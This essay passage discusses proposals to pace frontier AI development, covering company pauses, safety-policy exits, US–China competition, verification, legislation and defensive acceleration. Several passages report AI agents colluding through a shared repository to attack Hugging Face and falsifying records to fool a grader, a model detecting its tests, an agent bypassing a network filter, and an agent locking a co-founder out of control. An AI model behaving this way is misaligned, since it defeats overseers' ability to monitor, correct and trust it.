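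The best precedent for pacing is probably genetic engineering. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Seven months later they met at Asilomar in California, agreed on precautions and went back to work, and a large industry followed. But the scientists mostly worked at universities and depended on the same few funders. None of them had shareholders, or a rival that could take their customers during the pause.

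History gives little reason to hope that people will give up a very useful technology forever, but it shows that they can delay one. Barnett and colleagues concede that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible", and they end by inviting engineers to help speed things up, which would be pointless if nobody could change when the technology arrives. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, reads their essay as advice to join what you can't stop. Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that the essay treats humanity's ability to act together as fixed. He concedes that humanity isn't well coordinated now, but thinks it is getting better at it, and that a civilisation that could form intentions could choose its technologies.

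### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 two companies tried slowing down. The first pauses followed the July break-in at Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could exploit software flaws. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, OpenAI's agents began communicating through a software repository that their supposedly separate test environments shared. They attacked Hugging Face together, then altered records of their activity to fool the automated grader. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Amodei wrote that agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

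In August OpenAI held back its largest planned training run. In a podcast on ways to slow AI, 80,000 Hours (2026) links this to the discovery that OpenAI's model Astra was extremely good at hacking. OpenAI used the time to tighten its security and run more safety tests. It restarted the run on 28 August and began releasing Astra a few days later. The testers had told the company that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, because it detected about half the time that it was being tested.

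On 20 September an agent in another OpenAI training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a wider pause on training, testing or running its most capable models with tools. It said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research continued, and that Anthropic would wait longer if its security still wasn't good enough in January. Dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were to follow.

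Both companies still released frontier models during the autumn, as *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, notes. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, the month it went public. By 30 November it had paused further general releases of frontier models until it was better at flagging misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to pacing. Anthropic's share price rose 5 percent that day, which is weak evidence that investors will tolerate delays. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, the same article reports.

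These episodes show that a pause is possible despite competition. They also show how briefly a company can pause without losing its lead. Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead could take two such delays before a rival caught up.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use that model to make later ones more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. In his hypothetical, six more generations of Claude remain before AI reaches a critical level. Six 14-day waits would delay progress by at most 12 weeks, while the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law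 to require would delay it by at most 12 to 18 months. The actual delays could be shorter because engineers can keep working with older models during each wait. Amodei calls the 14 days a first small step, but the difference between the two totals gives a rough idea of how much more caution Anthropic would accept if its rivals had to match it.

Pausing alone will also set a company back further as AI does more of the research. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI says its agents already do about three days' work for every day its human researchers work. If a rival's research ran three times as fast as it does today, a company that stopped for a month would fall behind by three months of progress at today's pace, so the pressure to continue would be greatest when the systems were most dangerous.

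### The exits in the safety policies

Both companies have allowed for this pressure in writing. OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would have to announce the change publicly.

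Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to promise that the company would pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version in force since February 2026 drops that promise for cases where Anthropic has no significant lead over a competitor. The leader behaves the same way in *Racing to the Precipice*, where it can be only as safe as its lead allows.

Each clause makes sense for a company that expects to be overtaken, because holding back a dangerous model may protect few people if a reckless rival is about to release a similar one anyway. But the clauses interact badly, because one careless company could give OpenAI a reason to relax its safeguards, and a faster OpenAI could shrink the lead that Anthropic needs before it will pause.

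Anthropic said in June that it wouldn't stop alone because a pause by one laboratory would change who leads without producing the wider deliberation that the world needs (Quartz, 2026). It argued that a credible slowdown requires several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and check on each other. OpenAI argued that same week that democratic governments, not "private companies acting alone", must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

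### Would China overtake?

American companies could slow down together if Congress made them. ChinaTalk concluded in a December 2026 analysis that the United States could probably slow down without an agreement and stay ahead. It was testing the usual objection to a slowdown, which is that China would then take the lead.

The analysis starts from Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. IFP estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. That advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. Chinese companies make up about 6.5 months of it through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

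ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where riders save energy by staying close behind the leader. Followers can also steal secrets, copy methods that someone else has paid to test, and buy training data months later for much less. If American companies kept each new model private for six more months, their followers would also get it six months later. The gap between the models on sale would shrink, but the gap between the best models in each country might stay the same.

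If American companies stopped completely, Chinese companies would catch up in seven months at their recent pace. It might take them up to 13 months if they could move only as fast as their own chips allowed. That range includes the 12 months that Gan's deadline assumes, but it is far too short for a pause of many years without China.

Between these extremes, the United States could limit how much compute companies use to improve their models. Each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the one before, so halving compute would shorten the lead by less than half. An advantage of 16 times is four doublings, so if it gives a 13-month lead, each doubling accounts for a little over three months. American companies that gave up half their compute would keep nearly 10 months of that lead, and those that gave up three-quarters would keep 6.5. If distillation still closed 6.5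 months of the gap, though, the larger cut would leave them with no lead at all. ChinaTalk's conclusion that restrictions would give up "a chunk" of the lead but not all of it therefore holds for moderate limits but is doubtful for severe ones.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Epoch AI dates models by public release, but American companies often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so the analysis adds two months to the American lead. The figure for distillation is based on little evidence, some of it from experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

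The gap may also be much smaller than average in programming, the skill that matters most for automating AI research. Chinese companies have concentrated their copying there. In February Anthropic disclosed that Chinese companies had collected 16 million exchanges with Claude, about 13 million of them in a campaign by MiniMax that focused on coding agents. A campaign by Alibaba, disclosed in September, reached 151 million. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, but a customer can still see which files an agent edits and which tests it runs, and a rival can train on those actions.

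Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the reduction lasts, the American lead should grow towards 13 months. But Chinese companies would then depend less on American models, so an American slowdown would slow them less.

### What China says about pacing

The Global Times, a state-run Chinese newspaper, called the plan in Amodei's first essay an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The article isn't a formal government position, but its complaint has some basis. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while blocking its supply of chips and chipmaking equipment and its remote access to data centres, according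 to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). China has an obvious reason to refuse an agreement that would keep it in second place.

Export controls and an agreement can still support each other. A longer American lead gives American companies more time for safety work, and China might accept limits in return for chips. But the controls also increase what *Racing to the Precipice* calls enmity. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic's June proposal needs both countries to take part and is one piece of a strategy that also includes defence work and cybersecurity.

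After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced that it would have a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, with the next exchange due by November. The United States called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Amodei praised the channel in his second essay. It could keep either country from mistaking an escaped AI for an attack by the other, but it doesn't limit AI development. In November, Trump was still arguing against rules that would stifle AI.

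### What can inspectors check?

In the payoff table, a company gains 22 points by hurrying, whatever its rival does. A penalty of more than 22 points would make both companies take care if inspectors caught every offender. If they caught only half, the penalty would have to exceed 44 points. Penalties therefore have to be larger when inspection is weaker, and a government can't easily punish another nuclear power.

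Anthropic warned in June that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and use general-purpose inputs, according to Quartz. Inspectors can count chips and find very large data centres, but chip counts don't show how much a company has improved its methods. 80,000 Hours compares limiting compute to limiting a car's fuel, which works until engineers build a more efficient engine.

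OpenAI has proposed measuring the result instead, using a score called perplexity. A model reads a text and assigns a probability to each next word (strictly, each word fragment). If it typically gives the correct word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and a better model scores lower. Evaluators could run this test on newly written text that the model can't have seen. But the score doesn't reflect capabilities a company adds later by training the model to act as an agent or running thousands of copies together. A pacing rule would also reward companies for making their models look less capable than they are, so evaluators would have to run the test themselves on a company's best model.

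Amodei calls evaluators inside the companies the key to verifying any promise to pace AI development. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in but haven't given them access to everything an employee can see, partly to protect trade secrets. The American Conservative says that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. By contrast, bank supervisors, whom Amodei takes as a model, work for the government and can't lose the bank as a client.

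### From promises to law

Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that signs and then speeds up still gets its 72 points. According to InfoCom, Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that one company breaking its word could endanger the public.

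His second essay therefore asks Congress for binding rules that apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out the details:

- Companies would assess risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, and not only when they released it.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
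- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A qualified agency could extend the 60-to-90-day wait before a much more capable model helps to build its successors. Safety work would be exempt.
- Regulators could stop companies from training or using models above certain levels of capability if safety hadn't improved to match.

The last rule is the one that would control the pace of frontier AI development, and it is the least finished. Amodei proposes no values for the thresholds and would let an agency set them. thezvi also doubts that the testing rules would have much force. The major laboratories already test their models before release, so a law adds little unless it specifies what happens after a bad result.

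Other critics fear that the rules would be too powerful. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, said Amodei had spent pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would control the kill switch. The American Conservative predicts a cartel in which only rich companies can afford to comply. Exempting smaller companies would partly address this concern, but a company that caught up with the frontier would face the full cost of compliance just as it became a serious competitor.

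Without a law, companies that agree to pace AI might face antitrust trouble, because their pact could look very much like the kind of agreement between competitors to hold back products that can violate antitrust law. The risk is serious enough that Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) wrote a guide for lawyers, *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

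Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which may give a bill a better chance of passing. It would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto.

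## Is it better to choose which technologies go faster?

A slowdown requires companies and governments to hold back something they want, and they may refuse. Another approach is to change the order in which technologies arrive so that, for example, people have a vaccine before anyone can build the virus. Philosophers call this differential technological development.

In "Existential Risks" (2002), Bostrom proposed holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". In biology, for example, he favoured work on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors. He thought an advance that helped attack and defence equally would be neutral for security, unless a responsible country made it.

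On this view, the risk depends on how long a danger exists before there is protection against it. If an engineered virus becomes possible in 5 years and a good defence in 8, and each unprotected year carries a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, the three-year gap carries a total risk of about 6 percent. Bringing the defence forward by three years removes that risk, and so does delaying the virus by three years. An accelerationist can fairly point out that doubling the speed of everything also helps, because it shortens the gap to a year and a half. But making everything arrive two years sooner leaves the gap at three years.

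Jonas Sandbrink and four colleagues gave a fuller account in "Differential Technology Development" (2022). They distinguish technologies that increase risk from those that reduce it, and divide the second group into three kinds. Safety technologies make a dangerous technology less harmful, defensive technologies limit the damage it does without changing the technology, and substitutes offer similar benefits with less risk. For a coal-fired power station, carbon capture is a safety technology, a sea wall is a defence and a solar farm is a substitute. For AI, alignment is a safety technology and secure software is a defence. A narrow program that designs drugs but can't act on its own might be a substitute for a general agent.

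Solar power is an encouraging precedent. Governments subsidised it when it was expensive, and the price of panels fell by roughly 90 percent during the 2010s without anyone having to ban coal first.

### Buterin's d/acc

Buterin's d/acc adds a political aim. The "d" stands mainly for "defensive", but also for "decentralised", "democratic" and "differential". In "My techno-optimism" (2023), published a month after Andreessen's manifesto, he praises most technology and warns that delay usually does harm, but makes an exception for superintelligent AI. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), Nielsen observes that this stance isn't solely "stop", "slow down" or "go faster".

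Buterin divides defence into four fields. Physical defence includes power and communications that keep working in a war or disaster. Biological defence includes vaccines, air filters and testing sewage for new diseases. Cyber defence covers attacks where reasonable people would agree who the attacker is, such as a thief emptying a bank account, while information defence covers cases where they might not, such as a disputed political claim. His favourite example of information defence is Community Notes on the social network X, which attaches a correction to a post only if users who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

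In his January 2025 sequel, *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, Buterin (2025) reports progress on open-source vaccines and on cryptography that lets people prove a fact about themselves without revealing their identity. He wants defences that resemble democratic Switzerland more than a medieval castle, which defends a lord very well against other lords but also protects him from the peasants.

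He distrusts both accelerationists and their opponents on this point. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, quotes his complaint that too many plans to save the world involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". Verdon also distrusts central control, but he relies on markets to correct mistakes. Markets will probably supply too little defence, because people can benefit from it without paying. For example, clean air in a railway station protects everyone who passes through.

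As a fallback for AI itself, Buterin would begin with liability rules that make users, deployers and developers pay for the harm their systems cause. This would encourage care without giving an official the power to approve every model. But liability deters small disasters much better than the largest ones, because no company could pay for a disaster that killed a billion people, and after an extinction there would be nobody to sue.

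If liability looked too weak, he would support a "soft pause", which would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would keep running only if several international bodies renewed their approval each week. Each approval would cover every chip, so these bodies could stop all the chips but couldn't exempt favoured users. This is a clever way to address the worry about concentrated power, but it depends on governments putting the approval mechanism into chips well before they need it.

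If computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, cutting it by a factor of 10 to 100 would return it to its level about 20 to 40 months earlier, but would not undo advances in methods. The cut would also create an overhang of unused computing power, so ending the pause all at once would multiply the usable amount by 10 to 100.

### Giving defenders a head start

The developer of a model as good at hacking as Astra has to decide who gets it first. If the people who maintain important software get it first, they can find and fix flaws before criminals exploit them.

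Suppose a program that runs on a million machines has a flaw. The maintainers need 30 days to write and test a fix, and then half of the machines still without it install it every 30 days. One measure of the danger is the daily number of machines that attackers know how to break into, summed over all days. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the effect a 90-day head start can have.

| Who gets the AI | When attackers learn of the flaw | Exposure in machine-days |
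|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | Immediately | 73 million |
| Maintainers first, and the fix gives the flaw away | Day 30 | 43 million |
| Maintainers first, and the fix gives nothing away | Day 90 | 11 million |

A fix often reveals the flaw, because attackers can compare the old program with the new one and see what changed. The head start then removes only about 40 percent of the exposure, because most of the delay comes from people being slow to install updates. In March 2017 Microsoft published the fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry worm used that flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals.

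The defenders' head start also ends when attackers get an equally good AI. Chinese models, many of which anyone can download, trail American ones by about seven months. If a flaw stayed secret for seven months, only one machine in 64 would still lack the fix when attackers found it.

Choosing which defenders get the AI is also difficult. If 50 organisations receive it and each has a 1 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 40 percent. If 500 receive it, a leak is almost certain. But a list of 50 would probably consist of large companies and government agencies, and leave out the small hospitals that most need help. Buterin wants both defence and decentralisation, but here he has to give up some of one to get more of the other.

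Developers can instead give everyone the model and add filters that refuse requests to hack. But filters have trouble telling attackers from defenders, because both ask many of the same questions. Sy Campos described a case at his company in an account that Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in November 2026. A co-founder asked about reproducing an old software flaw so they could test a security product they were building. The question triggered a content filter that stopped the AI agent in charge of their other agents. An agent running on Astra 6.2 then took over the group and locked the co-founder out of his main way of controlling it.

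Checking orders for synthetic DNA favours defenders more clearly. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with sequences from dangerous viruses and toxins, and the check is of little use to an attacker. Mowshowitz noted in the same November post that the United States now had a national policy on such screening. It matters a great deal how many suppliers screen their orders, because an attacker needs only one that doesn't. An air filter, by contrast, protects the people in its building even if nobody else buys one.

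Microsoft researchers have already tested this defence with the same kind of AI tools that an attacker would use. In 2025 they reported in *Science* that these tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. They warned the makers of the software before publishing, and after an update it caught about 97 percent of the redesigned sequences most likely to work.

### When both sides get the same AI

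Most AI tools help both attackers and defenders, and general AI speeds up almost everything. It may still be possible to favour defence, because the two sides might not benefit equally from the same tool.

In "How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?" (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found that when both sides invest more, attackers may gain at first and defenders later. For example, a program might have 100 flaws, and an AI might give attackers and defenders the same independent chance of finding each one. Defenders fix every flaw they find. If the chance is 10 percent, attackers find 10 flaws on average, and defenders have already fixed one of those, which leaves 9 that attackers can use. At 50 percent, attackers can use 25. At 90 percent they can use 9 again, and at 99 percent about one.

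An accelerationist could use this as a reason to hurry through the dangerous middle. But one flaw may be all an attacker needs, and even at 99 percent there is a 63 percent chance that at least one remains. Programmers also keep writing new code with new flaws. Giving defenders a better tool than attackers have, or more time with the same tool, would be safer than waiting for the balance to shift by itself.

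Biology is probably worse for defenders. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise it until December, because trials took months. Faster AI could have saved only a few days of design work. Attackers don't have to run safety trials, so speeding everything up may help them more. Buterin's interest in air filters therefore makes sense, since people can install them years before an outbreak without knowing which virus will cause it.

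### Picking the wrong technology

Choosing which technologies to speed up requires guessing which ones will protect people, and experts often guess badly. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, showed how to train an AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, which they saw partly as safety work. OpenAI later used the method to make ChatGPT helpful enough for the public, and ChatGPT's success drew huge sums of money into the AI race.

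Buterin could answer that nobody needs to classify every invention. Better masks and cleaner indoor air are very unlikely to help someone build a weapon. Governments could fund the clear cases and leave the doubtful ones alone, which would help protect against a pandemic at low cost even if AI progress stalled tomorrow. But the clear cases mostly lie outside AI, and the hardest choices are about AI research itself. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) apply the idea to AI research by moving computing power from capability research to customers and safety work, which again requires telling capability research and safety research apart.

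Buterin is also optimistic because people have fixed problems that technology caused, such as smog and damage to the ozone layer. Critics reply that people had years to react to those problems and might get no second chance with a misaligned superintelligence. Buterin partly accepts this, which is why he treats superintelligence as an exception.

### Do these defences work against AI?

Defences meant to stop human attackers would also stop some attacks by misaligned AI. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face by exploiting software flaws, so fewer flaws would have made the break-in harder. An AI that tried to kill people with a virus would have to get past DNA screening and air filters.

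These defenses do much less against an AI that people have already let in. A company's own agents have its passwords and permission to change its code, so better security against outsiders doesn't keep them out. Campos's co-founder lost control to a system that he was using on purpose. And if people slowly hand over their jobs and decisions to AI, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, there may be no attack to defend against.

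Here the safety technologies in Sandbrink's scheme matter more than the defensive ones. Researchers need ways to align AI, contain it and check what it is doing. Mowshowitz describes one such tool, Anthropic's Siren, which tests whether AI agents will try to escape from any of 26 closed environments when tempted. But even good safety tools take time to use, and a developer can sell its next model without them. Defensive acceleration therefore works much better with some restraint on frontier AI, as Buterin concedes with his soft pause.

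In the longer term, he hopes people will keep up with AI by connecting their brains to computers. These connections would have to improve enormously before superintelligence arrived. Today's implants let some paralysed people move a cursor or produce speech, but that is nowhere near enough to supervise a system that thinks far faster than people do.

### Slower AI as faster AI

Some people would accept a slower frontier because they want useful AI sooner. Rao (2026), a technology writer, takes this position in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, which he first published in his newsletter on 13 September, the day after Amodei asked for a slower pace. The essay's subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapts a military saying that means people who hurry lose more time to mistakes than they save.

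Whether haste slows AI development depends on how often it causes trouble and how long the trouble lasts. Suppose a company builds a new model every four months, with a 30 percent chance each time of an accident that stops work for six months. It needs 5.8 months per model on average. A careful company that takes five months and has a 5 percent chance of such an accident needs 5.3, so it is faster overall. But if an accident stops work for only one month, the hasty company needs 4.3 months and the careful one about 5. OpenAI's largest training run was back under way within weeks in August, and interruptions that short don't make the hasty company slower. A worse accident or an angry government could easily stop work for long enough to make the careful company faster.

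The case is stronger if success means useful work rather than the most powerful model. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, argues that today's models could transform science, medicine and the economy even if companies built nothing stronger. Slower frontier development would give hospitals and firms time to catch up with those models. *Should we pace AI self improvement*, an August article by researchers at IFP, suggests that with good preparation, AI might progress faster and spread more widely while people keep the risks under control.

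Someone can want useful AI sooner without caring which technologies protect people. A company could delay its most powerful model for six months and use the time to make its shopping assistant more reliable. That might well bring useful AI sooner, but it wouldn't advance d/acc, because Buterin would want the time spent on fixing software flaws and cleaning the air. He could also fund a vaccine that anyone may copy, and he wouldn't need to ask any laboratory to slow down.

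*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes a version of pacing that combines the two aims. Developers would go faster when people felt comfortable with the state of security and resilience, and slower when they didn't. Under such a rule, every software flaw that defenders fixed would be a reason to let AI speed up, so accelerationists would have a selfish motive to pay for the repairs.
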